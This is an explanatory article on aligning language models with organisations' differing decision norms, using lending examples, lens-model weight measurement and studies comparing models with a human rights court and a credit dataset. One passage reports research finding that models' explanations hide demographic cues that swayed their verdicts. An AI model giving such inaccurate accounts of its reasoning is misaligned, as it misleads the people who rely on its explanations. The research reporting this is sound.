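# Aligning AI with several organisations or stakeholders whose decision norms differ

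## Alignment with one target and alignment with many

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. It requires an alignment target, which is whatever a system's behaviour should match, such as a person's wishes, a written policy or a record of past decisions. Choosing a target involves deciding what to match and whose. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguished instructions, intentions, preferences and values, which can differ. For example, an assistant that clears a backlog of loan applications by refusing them all has followed its instruction but not the intention behind it. The target could be that of an individual, a group, a company, a country or all of humanity, as Kenton and colleagues (2021) listed in *Alignment of Language Agents*.

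A company fits awkwardly on that list because it consists of many people who have to act as one. Companies and public bodies now use large language models (systems that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks) for work their staff used to do, including deciding individual cases. These organisations usually want the model to decide as they would.

Someone has to set the target before testing whether a model meets it. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that if people reconstruct the intention after seeing the outcome, they can call almost any harm "unintended", and "misalignment" comes to mean whatever went wrong. Großmann argues that setting the target is hard because people disagree about what it should be, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and the target changes. Sometimes the AI system itself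 changes it. Loan officers who see a model's recommendations every day may start to lend differently, so next year's record of "how we decide" will partly reflect the model's influence.

### The case for a single target

Single-target alignment treats one target as given and counts any departure from it as error. This is sensible for an organisation, partly because it is held accountable for what its system does. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, describe the organisation as a principal, a party the system acts for and whose instructions carry authority. The model is its agent, and misalignment is a gap between what the agent does and what the principal intended. The organisation cannot see inside the model, yet users usually blame the organisation when its chatbot fails.

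In lending, the law adds to that pressure. The US consumer finance regulator's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (CFPB, 2023) told creditors using AI that they could not cite a reason from a sample checklist unless it accurately and specifically identified why they had refused credit. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, similarly advises mortgage lenders that they are responsible for the reasons behind a refusal even when the model is proprietary or nobody can interpret it. A lender that must explain its decisions has good reason to want them based on its own criteria.

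The model also does its job under the organisation's policy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a system serving someone in a particular role should follow the normative criteria appropriate to that role. This only partly supports the single-target view, because a credit officer's role includes obeying lending law whatever the employer's manual says.

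Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, observe that an organisation wants a model to adopt its specified policy so that deployment is safe and predictable. Two applicants with identical files should get the same answer, and a supervisor should be able to say in advance what it will be. An organisation doesn't get neutrality by declining to set a target, because Weller and Barkett found that models given no guidance already weigh evidence in widely different ways. A lender that specifies nothing therefore still gets somebody's policy, without knowing whose it is.

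Evaluators of business chatbots make the same assumption. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 30 imitation companies, each with its own policies, and wrote requests that involved several of those policies at once. Each request came with an explicit list of what to provide and what to avoid, and a reply that didn't follow the list counted as an error. The error rate across nine models was 33.1%, which suggests that matching a target is hard even when nobody disputes what it is.

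### How feedback from many people becomes one signal

Developers commonly shape chat models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer $y$ a single number $r(y)$. Bao, Huang and colleagues note in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) that most use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))})$. Developers then tune the chat model to produce answers with high reward. If 60 of 100 raters pick A, the formula puts A's reward about 0.41 above B's, whether all hundred found the choice close or sixty firmly wanted A and forty firmly wanted B. Tuning then pushes the model towards A for everyone.

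Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this procedure fits the "average" preference and treats human variation as noise. They also compared models' answers with opinion surveys before and after alignment tuning, using a measure of distance where zero means identical distributions. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2, the distance rose from 0.40 to 0.55 for Japanese respondents and from 0.37 to 0.53 for American respondents. It rose in all their other comparisons except GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. These models are old, so these figures don't show how large the shift would be in current ones.

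Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters typically judge answers against standards such as harmlessness, and that their choices are data about those standards. The "average" here is therefore not quite an average of what people like. Someone has to write the standards, and *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) counts annotation guidelines and the rules for resolving disagreement between raters among the decisions that organisations make when they align a model. A lender that buys a general-purpose model therefore starts from a target that another organisation has chosen.

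### Two lenders and one application

A loan applicant has never missed a payment, started her present job seven months ago and wants to repay over four years. A savings bank approves the loan and an online lender refuses it, though both have read the same file correctly.

They differ in their decision norm: the rule, written or not, by which a party goes from evidence to a decision. Each recorded piece of evidence about the case is a cue. A weight expresses how strongly, and in which direction, a cue moves the decision, and the cut-off is how strong the weighted evidence must be before a no becomes a yes. With invented numbers, the two norms might look like this:

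| Cue | Savings bank | Online lender |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | +3 | +2 |
| Less than a year in the job | −1 | −3 |
| Four-year term | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +1 | −2 |
| Cut-off | above 0 | above 0 |
| Decision | approve | refuse |

The online lender could have reached the same refusal with the savings bank's weights by requiring a total above 2. The applicant could not tell from the decision alone whether the lender had done this.

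Weller and Barkett note that real lenders' credit policies vary substantially with their appetite for risk, their customers and the regulations they work under. A savings bank that has watched a customer's account for ten years can perhaps safely overlook her new job, but an online lender that has never dealt with her can't. Much of a norm may also exist only in practice. Weller and Barkett stress that much of an organisation's knowledge lies in routines and professional judgment, which staff cannot fully put into words.

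### Three levels of difference

When decision norms differ between organisations, as with the two lenders, each organisation can in principle have its own model, or its own instructions for a shared one, without interfering with the other.

Norms also differ between teams within one organisation. Branch staff at the savings bank want to keep a good customer, the risk department worries about defaults, and the compliance office wants one of the cues removed. Separate models would not help much, because the bank has to send the applicant one answer. Even the bank's official sources can conflict. Weller and Barkett ask whether a model should follow an organisation's historical practice, its stated ethical commitments or current regulatory standards.

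Finally, an organisation's norm can differ from those of the people it affects. Anyone affected by a decision is a stakeholder, whether or not the system takes instructions from them. Bao and colleagues use a narrower term, "legitimate stakeholders", for groups whose welfare, rights, institutional role, domain authority or accountability obligations a decision materially affects. The applicant easily meets this definition. She may have changed jobs for a higher salary and regard those seven months as a point in her favour, but the online lender's model does not take instructions from her.

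### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who reject a single averaged target call their goal pluralistic alignment. Most use terms from Sorensen and colleagues, who defined three things a pluralistic model might do. Suppose someone asks a model whether a lender should approve the application above.

Under Overton pluralism, the model's answer presents the range of reasonable positions. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. So the model might set out the case for approving the loan, for offering a smaller sum, and for waiting until she has been in the job a year. A credit committee could use that answer, but an automated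 system that has to return a yes or a no could not. If the range includes weak positions that should have been left out, the answer also makes them look more reasonable than they are.

Steerable pluralism is the aim that a model can faithfully adopt whichever perspective someone specifies. Such a model would approve the loan under the savings bank's policy and refuse it under the online lender's. Somebody still has to decide which perspectives are acceptable, since a lender could give the model a discriminatory policy. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes invite stereotypes, so a vague instruction such as "decide like a cautious lender" may well produce a caricature of caution.

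Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer as often as a reference population does. If 50 of 100 loan officers would approve a loan, 30 would offer a smaller sum and 20 would refuse, the model should give those answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. This would suit a researcher simulating how loan officers respond to a new rule, but an applicant would not want her loan to depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues say that such randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

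Weller and Barkett regard steerable pluralistic alignment as the kind most relevant to organisations, and most lenders would indeed ask for a model that follows their own policy. A defender of single-target alignment can accept this while conceding little, since each lender still has one target and the model only switches between them. The disagreement begins when one lender holds several norms, or when several parties have a claim on the same decision. It therefore helps to follow Engelmann and Movva (2025), who in *LLMs’ Pluralistic Compatibility* ask researchers to state the goals of pluralistic alignment and why pluralism matters in the application at hand.

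### What researchers have studied

Organisations hardly figure in this literature as parties with norms of their own. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and sorted 29 of them by the kind of pluralism they pursued and the people whose judgments defined success. Some works fell into more than one cell, which gives 38 entries:

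| | Whole population | Country or region | Demographic or social subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The grid has no column for organisations. Wu and Bodhwani discuss work on individuals, online communities and professional roles, but leave it out of the grid unless it also tests a model against one of the three listed groups. Their counts cover only the works they collected, and an empty cell may partly reflect their sorting rules. Still, the pattern fits Weller and Barkett's complaint that researchers have focused on differences between people and largely neglected differences between organisations.

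### The argument against a single target

Those who argue against a single target accept that organisations are accountable and need predictable models. But they conclude that "decide as the organisation would" is an incomplete instruction until someone has said which norm the model should follow, who chose it and how anyone would check. Their argument has four premises.

1. Matching decisions does not show matching norms. The savings bank and the online lender both approve a customer with a clean record and ten years in the job, and both refuse one with missed payments and a new job. A model could agree with the savings bank on a thousand files like these while weighing the evidence as the online lender does.

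2. An organisation often has no single norm. Its teams may disagree with one another, and its practice with its written policy. Management can settle the matter by decree, but it has then chosen a target, and a record of past decisions could not have made that choice for it.

3. Some differences between norms are legitimate. Without this premise, a defender of the single target could reply that one of the two lenders is simply wrong and that every model should learn the better norm. The word "some" matters, because the premise gives no cover to a lender that marks applicants down for their nationality.

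4. Merging the norms loses what matters. Average the two lenders' weights and the applicant scores −0.5, so the merged norm turns away a customer the savings bank wanted. Remove the penalty for the four-year term and she scores +0.5, so the same norm now accepts a borrower the online lender would still refuse.

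## Measuring how a decision-maker weighs evidence

The argument against a single target assumes that two parties can reach the same decisions while weighing the evidence differently. Testing this assumption requires measuring both output agreement and process alignment. Output agreement is the share of cases in which two decision-makers reach the same decision, and anyone with both sets of decisions can calculate it. Process alignment is the degree to which a model gives cues the same weights as the organisation does. It is harder to measure because the weights are not recorded, so researchers have to infer them from decisions.

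### The lens model

The usual method comes from the lens model of human judgment, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik set out in 1952. For example, a loan officer who wants to know whether an applicant will repay has to judge from cues such as income and savings, each loosely related to repayment. These cues are the lens. One side of the model weights each cue by how it relates to repayment, and the other by how the loan officer uses it. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain that her judgments will match the outcome to the extent that the two sets of weights match.

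Researchers can also compare a decision-maker's judgements with those of a second decision-maker instead of with the outcome. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe this method for studying agreement between two people who judge the same cases. Weller and Barkett apply it to an organisation and a language model. The method suits lenders, who never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

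### From past decisions to weights

Policy capturing estimates a decision-maker's weights from a set of its decisions. The analyst first codes the cues by turning each file into a row of numbers. A loan's duration is already a number, but housing has to be split into several yes-or-no columns, such as "owner" and "tenant". Weller and Barkett then standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. A value of +1 then means "one standard deviation above average" for every cue, so a weight on months can be compared with a weight on euros.

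The next step is to fit a regression, a formula that predicts the decisions from the cues. For yes-or-no decisions the common choice is logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here $p$ is the probability of approval, the $x$'s are the cues, the $b$'s are their weights, and the constant $b_0$ serves as the cut-off. Software finds the values of the $b$'s, including $b_0$, that make the recorded decisions most probable. With a weight of 0.7, raising that cue by one standard deviation roughly doubles the odds of approval. Weller and Barkett use a "ridge" version, which penalises large weights so that sparse data don't produce extreme ones.

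The analyst then fits the same regression to the model's decisions and has two lists of weights, $a$ for the organisation and $b$ for the model. Weller and Barkett compare the lists by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_kb_k}{\sqrt{a_1^2 + \dots + a_k^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2 + \dots + b_k^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of weights have the same proportions, 0 when their directions are unrelated, and −1 when the proportions are the same but every sign is flipped.

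### Two lenders with a cosine of 0.8

Suppose two lenders look only at income and savings, both standardised. Lender A gives income a weight of 2 and savings a weight of 1. Lender B gives income a weight of 1 and savings a weight of 2. Each approves an applicant whose weighted total is above zero. The cosine between their weight vectors is $(2 \times 1 + 1 \times 2)/(\sqrt{5} \times \sqrt{5}) = 0.8$.

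How often the two lenders disagree depends on who applies. Both approve applicants who are above average on both cues and refuse those who are below average on both, so they can disagree only about mixed cases. An applicant one standard deviation above average on income and one below on savings scores +1 with Lender A and −1 with Lender B.

If the cues follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the lenders disagree on a share $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of applicants, where $r$ is the correlation between the lenders' totals. With uncorrelated cues, $r$ is 0.8 and they disagree on about 20% of applicants. If income and savings correlate at 0.8, mixed cases become rarer, $r$ rises to 0.98, and they disagree on about 7%. The table also includes a population in which people with high incomes tend to have low savings.

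| Correlation between income and savings | Cosine of the weights | Correlation between the lenders' totals | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 7% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 20% |
| −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 50% |

Suppose that both lenders start with mid-career salaried customers, whose savings rise with their income. An auditor would find that the lenders agree on 93% of files and might conclude that they share a policy. Then both begin lending to pensioners with large savings and small incomes, and to young professionals with small savings and large incomes. If the averages and spreads stay the same but the correlation between savings and income falls to −0.8, the lenders disagree on half of all applicants, even though neither has changed its policy.

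A lender that tests a model on last year's files faces the same limit as the auditor. High output agreement is good evidence of how the model will handle applicants who resemble last year's, but much weaker evidence for other applicants.

### Splitting agreement into its parts

Two decision-makers can also disagree because one of them is erratic. The lens model equation, which Tucker published in 1964, separates the possibilities. It applies to judgments on a numerical scale, such as a risk score, and to weights from ordinary linear regression. For two lenders it reads:

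$$r_{AB} = G\,R_A\,R_B + C\sqrt{1-R_A^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_B^2}$$

- $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the lenders' actual judgments.
- $G$, the matching term, is the correlation between what the two sets of fitted weights predict.
- $R_A$ and $R_B$ measure how closely each lender's judgments follow its own fitted weights. Karelaia and Hogarth call this consistency.
- $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the judgments that the two regressions fail to predict.

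Two lenders with different weights ($G = 0.8$) who apply them carefully ($R = 0.9$ each) make judgments that correlate at about 0.65, assuming nothing is shared in the remainder ($C = 0$). Under the same assumption, two lenders with identical weights ($G = 1$) who apply them less carefully ($R = 0.8$ each) make judgments that correlate at 0.64. The correlations are almost the same, but the first pair has to settle whose weights to use, while the second pair needs better training or a checklist. The second situation is common. People who see identical cues twice often judge them differently (Brunswik Society, 2025).

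The matching term equals the cosine when the cues are standardised and uncorrelated. In general it is

$$G = \frac{a^{\top}\Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^{\top}\Sigma\, b}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the table of correlations between the cues. With uncorrelated cues $\Sigma$ drops out and the cosine remains. The third column of numbers in the lenders' table is $G$, and it runs from 0.98 to 0 while the cosine stays at 0.8. An organisation that wants to know how many of its present applicants would get a different answer should look at $G$. The cosine is the better warning of what may happen when the applicants change.

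### What studies of human judges found

Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 78 papers covering 259 task settings and almost 320,000 judgments. (*Determinants of linear judgment*, the version published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2008, covers 249 settings from 86 papers.) In these studies one side of the lens was the true outcome, so the matching term measures how well people's weights fitted the facts. The matching term averaged 0.81, with a median of 0.91. Consistency averaged 0.80, and the correlation between judgment and outcome averaged 0.55.

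People therefore tended to have roughly suitable weights but to apply them inconsistently. Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated that replacing each judge with the judge's own fitted weights, applied without variation, would raise the average correlation with the outcome from 0.55 to 0.64. Linear weights leave out any special knowledge a judge has, but on average the gain from consistency outweighed that loss.

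These results may not carry over to loan files. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but 0.71 in tasks with more, and a loan file usually has many more than three. Most of the tasks were also done in a laboratory. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* later argued that earlier pooled analyses had not properly corrected for problems such as measurement error, which may have biased their estimates.

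Smith, Gilhooly and Walker (*Factors influencing prescribing decisions in the treatment of depression*, 2003) studied a situation closer to that of an organisation with a written policy. They gave 40 general practitioners in the Grampian region of Scotland 20 written cases and estimated how much weight each doctor gave to each cue. They pooled these weights and compared them with weights derived from clinical guidelines. The guidelines gave more weight than the doctors did to how long symptoms had lasted. The doctors also gave weight to particular symptoms, such as thoughts of suicide and disturbed sleep, and to the patient's treatment preference. They prescribed antidepressants more often than the guidelines recommended, and they differed considerably from one another. Twenty cases are few for estimating one doctor's weights on several cues, so the pooled comparison is probably more reliable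 than the estimates for any single doctor.

### What the weights leave out

Weller and Barkett warn that a high cosine similarity shows agreement only on the cues they coded. They treat it as a proxy for a shared decision process, which they don't claim to have observed.

**Uncoded cues.** A loan officer may know that the applicant's employer is about to close, although no column in the data records it. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the remainder term $C$ averaged 0.03 when experimenters gave judges the cue values and 0.13 when judges had to work the values out themselves. The higher average suggests that those judges were using information the investigators had left out.

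Fisch, Hammond and colleagues (1981), in *An Experimental Study of the Clinical Judgment of General Physicians*, tested the effect of the cue list. Fifteen physicians judged 80 profiles of depressed patients, first from the cues of a standard depression scale and then from cues that each physician chose. With their own cues, most of them followed a more complex policy, and did so more consistently. Some of the apparent carelessness in a regression may therefore come from careful use of a cue that the researchers did not code.

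**Interactions.** Seven months in a job might matter to a lender only if the applicant has also missed payments. A weighted sum cannot represent this kind of condition, but leaving it out often reduces accuracy only slightly. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) cites older research in which linear formulas fitted human judgments well and more complex patterns explained only a small part of the variation. Similarly, in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), adding nonlinear terms only slightly improved the fit to a language model's scores for job candidates. However, a regression can fit well on average and still miss a rare rule, such as a lender refusing every applicant with a particular combination of debts that appears in one file in 500.

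**Correlated cues.** When income and savings rise together, past decisions contain little information about which of them mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes this as a basic obstacle to inferring preferences from choices, since the options usually differ in many ways at once. In an ordinary linear regression with two cues, a correlation of 0.8 widens the margin of error on each weight by two thirds, and the analyst needs nearly three times as many files to compensate. The ridge penalty makes the estimates more stable but also pulls the weights of correlated cues towards each other. Lender A's (2, 1) and Lender B's (1, 2) would both move towards equal weights, making the lenders look more alike than they are.

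Wojtowicz and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to describe the inferred preferences in ordinary language and let people correct them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and film choices, with about 450 participants each, the corrections improved predictions of choices not used to fit the preference model. An organisation could show its fitted weights to the staff who made the decisions, though they might prefer weights that make them look good.

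The cosine compares two parties' weights but leaves out the constant $b_0$, which sets the cut-off for approval. Suppose Lender C has the same weights as Lender A but approves only totals above 2. With uncorrelated, normally distributed cues, Lender A approves half of all applicants and Lender C about 19%. They disagree on 31% of applicants despite a cosine of 1, whereas A and B disagreed on 20% with a cosine of 0.8. The lens model equation has the same gap. Doherty and colleagues point out that it rests on correlations, which do not reflect differences in averages, though an extended version includes them. Reporting each party's approval rate beside the cosine would reveal differences like the one between A and C.

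A cosine also needs a baseline, because it tends to be high when every number in both lists is positive. The ratings 5, 4, 5, 4 and 4, 5, 4, 5 move in opposite directions, yet their cosine is 0.98. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) leaves the cosine out of its main text for this reason, since its ratings all lie between 1 and 6. The two lenders' weights are also all positive, since both lenders reward income and savings. If two lenders picked their weights at random from all directions in which both weights are positive, their cosine would average 0.81, so A and B, at 0.8, are no more alike than two random lenders would be on average. Weller and Barkett's weights can be negative, which lessens the problem. They also report the ordinary correlation between the two lists, which would be −1 for the ratings above.

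### How much evidence a belief is worth

Regression weights describe how a decision-maker responds to a finished file. Organisations also add to files, as when a borrower makes another month's payments, and two models that agree on the current file may respond differently to the new information.

Suppose one person has seen one head in two tosses of a coin, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If each started with no view about the coin, both should put the chance of heads at 0.5. After one more head, the first should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) used this difference in an experiment to separate what a language model believes from how much evidence it treats the belief as resting on. The paper calls the second quantity the belief's "weight". It is a number of observations and is unrelated to the weight of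 a cue.

Models received either a toss-by-toss record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the same tosses as two totals. An ideal reasoner would treat the two as equivalent. Each model then saw $m = 16$ new tosses, and the experiment measured how much of the old belief survived ($a$) and how much the new tosses contributed ($S$). The old belief carried the weight of $w = m \times a/S$ observations. An ideal reasoner weights the old belief and the new evidence 4 to 1, so $w = 16 \times 4 = 64$.

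Across nine models with publicly available parameters, the 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 observations when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. For six of the nine, Li and colleagues also chose records and summaries that had produced nearly the same estimate and added the same 16 tosses to both. The estimates then diverged in five of the six models. In four of those, the summary's estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record's, and in the fifth, the record's moved 2.5 times as far as the summary's.

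The gap between summaries and records closed when three of the models reasoned in writing before they answered. They wrote down the totals, added the new tosses, and counted the old evidence as 58 to 67 observations in either form. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 counted both forms as about 64 observations, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as a record.

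Coin tosses are much simpler than credit histories, so these figures don't apply directly to lending. But they give a lender reason to check whether a model weighs "60 of 64 payments on time" the same way as the 64 payments listed one by one. Policy capturing would not detect a difference, because both versions produce the same row of numbers.

### Stated reasons and fitted weights

Asking a model which cues it relied on is much easier than policy capturing. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared the two methods. Models from four families chose between pairs of drugs, public policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high, and the model named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni then fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices and tested it on new pairs.

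The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute it identified as decisive matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. Part of this disagreement came from cases where the top two attributes mattered almost equally. When the comparison used the option each model had actually chosen, the regression and the model disagreed in 42% of those cases and in 11% of cases where one attribute clearly led.

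Freedman and Toni tested which account was more accurate in 314 cases where the two disagreed. They deleted one attribute from the description and asked the model again. Deleting the attribute identified by the regression changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The regression was therefore the better guide, though the model's stated reasons clearly had some connection with its choices.

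Developers can strengthen that connection through training. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models from 2024 on examples of choices that followed randomly generated weights, without showing them the weights. They then asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to the model's choices was 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose to about 0.7 for kinds of choice not used in the training. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best result recorded for people is about 0.80.

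Explanations are least reliable when the cue that influenced a verdict is embarrassing to admit. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models judged pieces of writing to which researchers had attached labels about the author, such as age, gender or education. The labels shifted verdicts by about 18% on average for factual answers and 23% for open-ended writing, but the models' explanations never mentioned gender and almost never mentioned age. A lender that has to explain its refusals therefore takes a risk if it copies a model's explanation into the letter.

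Fitted weights can also be less reliable than the reasons people state. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports a study of what people reward in AI answers. The researchers split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated that person's weights from each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02, although the study had found evidence across the whole group that people differed in stable ways. The reasons people gave were far more consistent, correlating at 0.55 to 0.76 between the halves. There were too few conversations per person to estimate individual weights reliably, and anyone comparing those weights with the stated reasons could easily have attributed a mismatch to unreliable reasons.

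An organisation can test how much a model relies on a disputed cue by experiment. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) changed one cue at a time in cases given to 13 models and kept the rest of each case fixed. It also asked each model directly to identify the cue, and found that models that recognised a cue did not necessarily rely on it to the same degree. A lender can run the same experiment on a model by changing "seven months in the job" to "seven years" and submitting the file again. It can't rerun the decisions its loan officers made last year, so it will usually have to estimate its own weights by regression.

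## Two studies comparing models with a court and a bank

Weller and Barkett used policy capturing to compare language models with two organisations, the European Court of Human Rights and a German bank. On the court's cases, models that weighed the evidence more like the court also reached its verdicts more often. On the bank's files, this link almost disappeared. Weller and Barkett conclude that models can learn an organisation's norm when it rests on stable, public standards, but not reliably when the norm is contested. The court study supports the claim about stable, public standards, with some reservations. The bank study provides very little evidence for the claim about contested norms, because its data do not record the bank's decisions.

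### The court study

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights, and Article 6 of the convention guarantees a fair trial. Weller and Barkett took 1,000 Article 6 cases; the court had found a violation in half of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 yes-or-no cues, using a codebook based on the court's case law. The cues fall into nine families, including delay, legal counsel and the integrity of the tribunal.

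A regression on these cues captured part of how the court decides, with an AUC of 0.714. This means that if someone picked one violation case and one other case at random, the regression would give the violation the higher score 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the regression would get about 66% of verdicts right. Much of what influenced the judges must therefore lie outside the 45 cues, or in combinations of cues that a weighted sum cannot represent.

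Ten models from American, European and Chinese companies then decided each case from a structured profile. At baseline they had no guidance. In a second condition, externalisation, Weller and Barkett gave the models the court's estimated weights in words, describing heavily weighted cues as strong indicators and the others as moderate or weak. In a third condition, which they call introspective, they showed each model how its baseline weights had differed from the court's and told it to correct itself.

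Without guidance, the models varied widely in how closely their weights matched the court's. GPT-5.4-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 had the highest cosines with the court (0.844, 0.842 and 0.824), followed by Qwen 3.6 Plus (0.750), Gemma 4 (0.710) and Minimax M2.7 (0.592). The weights of Mistral Large (0.083) and DeepSeek-v3.2 (0.062) were almost unrelated to the court's, and those of Claude Haiku 4.5 (−0.057) and GPT-5.4-nano (−0.211) leaned slightly in the opposite direction. Neither price nor general benchmark scores explained the order, so an organisation could not have found the closest match by buying the most expensive model. These companies have since released newer models, to which the individual figures may not apply.

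Across the ten models and three conditions, the cosine correlated with accuracy at 0.85. The 30 points are not independent, because each model contributes three. Even if we count them as only ten independent points, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.47 to 0.96, so the link is clearly positive.

### What guidance changed

Externalisation raised the cosine for eight of the ten models, but only three of the gains were statistically significant. GPT-5.4-nano went from −0.211 to 0.695, Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.057 to 0.625, and Minimax M2.7 from 0.592 to 0.768. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 gained only 0.045 each, which Weller and Barkett attribute to a ceiling effect, since both models already weighed the cues much as the court did. A ceiling can't explain the results for Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2, which both started near zero and made no significant gain.

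Self-correction was riskier. It raised the cosine for six of the ten models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.698, slightly higher than with the court's weights. But feedback on Grok 4.1 Fast's remaining errors lowered its cosine from 0.842 to 0.496, although its weights had been among the closest to the court's. An organisation that did not measure Grok's weights again after the feedback would have deployed the worse version.

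### Reservations about the court study

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest cosine, which is a little suspicious because it also coded the cues. It may have interpreted labels in the profiles, such as "tribunal integrity", the same way it had when coding, an advantage the other models lacked. This could explain a narrow lead but is unlikely to explain the overall spread. Grok, from a different company, scored only 0.002 less, while GPT-5.4-nano, from the same family as the coder, came last. Having humans code a few hundred cases would show whether the court's estimated weights depend on the coder.

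The court also writes its account of the facts after reaching a verdict, so if GPT-5.4-mini worked from that account, some cues may contain hints of the outcome. Any such hints were probably weak, since the AUC was only 0.714. Weller and Barkett note that the cues with the most weight agree with earlier computational studies of the court.

A high cosine on 45 cues also doesn't guarantee that a lawyer would recognise the model's reasoning. *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques for explaining ECtHR case outcome* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers extracted the passages behind models' predictions of violations and showed them to legal experts. The passages scored well on tests of whether they had driven the predictions, but they differed substantially from the experts' own reasons. Those models used case texts rather than coded cues, so the result is compatible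 with a cosine of 0.84. It still shows that a model can predict this court's decisions for reasons that specialists reject, even though the court publishes its doctrine.

### The bank study

For the second study, Weller and Barkett used the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 consumer loan files that researchers have used for decades. Each file has 20 cues, including the loan's duration and amount and the borrower's age, credit history, employment and housing. Of the borrowers, 700 are labelled as good credit risks and 300 as bad. Weller and Barkett based their comparisons on 600 files, 300 from each class.

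The bank study used five of the ten models, chosen to span the range of cosines in the court study. The conditions were the same, except that the externalised weights were presented as bank policy. At baseline the models classified between 44% and 54% of the files correctly, about the rate expected by chance. A regression on the same cues reached 71.5%, roughly the most any weighted sum of them could achieve.

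The models reached these similar accuracies in very different ways. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini 68%. Because the set is balanced, each model's approval rate and accuracy together determine how many good and bad borrowers it approved:

| Model | Approved, of 600 | Good borrowers among them | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 33 | 24 (73%) | 52.5% | 321 |
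| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 38 (69%) | 53.5% | 347 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 225 | 109 (48%) | 48.8% | 771 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 303 | 134 (44%) | 44.2% | 1,011 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 408 | 199 (49%) | 48.3% | 1,146 |

The last column applies a rule from the dataset's original documentation, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), under which approving a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. By that measure GPT-5.4-mini's errors cost more than three times as much as DeepSeek's, although their accuracies are only about four points apart. (Refusing all 600 applicants would cost 300, less than any of the five models.)

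DeepSeek and Haiku could not have scored well on accuracy, whatever their weights. A model that approves 33 of 600 applicants gets at most 55.5% right, even if all 33 are good borrowers. About 70% of the applicants these two models approved were in fact good, so they had some ability to tell borrowers apart but applied an extremely strict cut-off. GPT-5.4-nano, by contrast, approved about half the applicants and still did worse than chance.

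### How the credit figures changed

Weller and Barkett revised some of these results after posting a first version in May 2026.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline cosines with the benchmark | −0.229 to 0.503 | near zero |
| Accuracy of the regression | 75.1% | 71.5% |
| Accuracy of the models | 44–54% | 44–54% |
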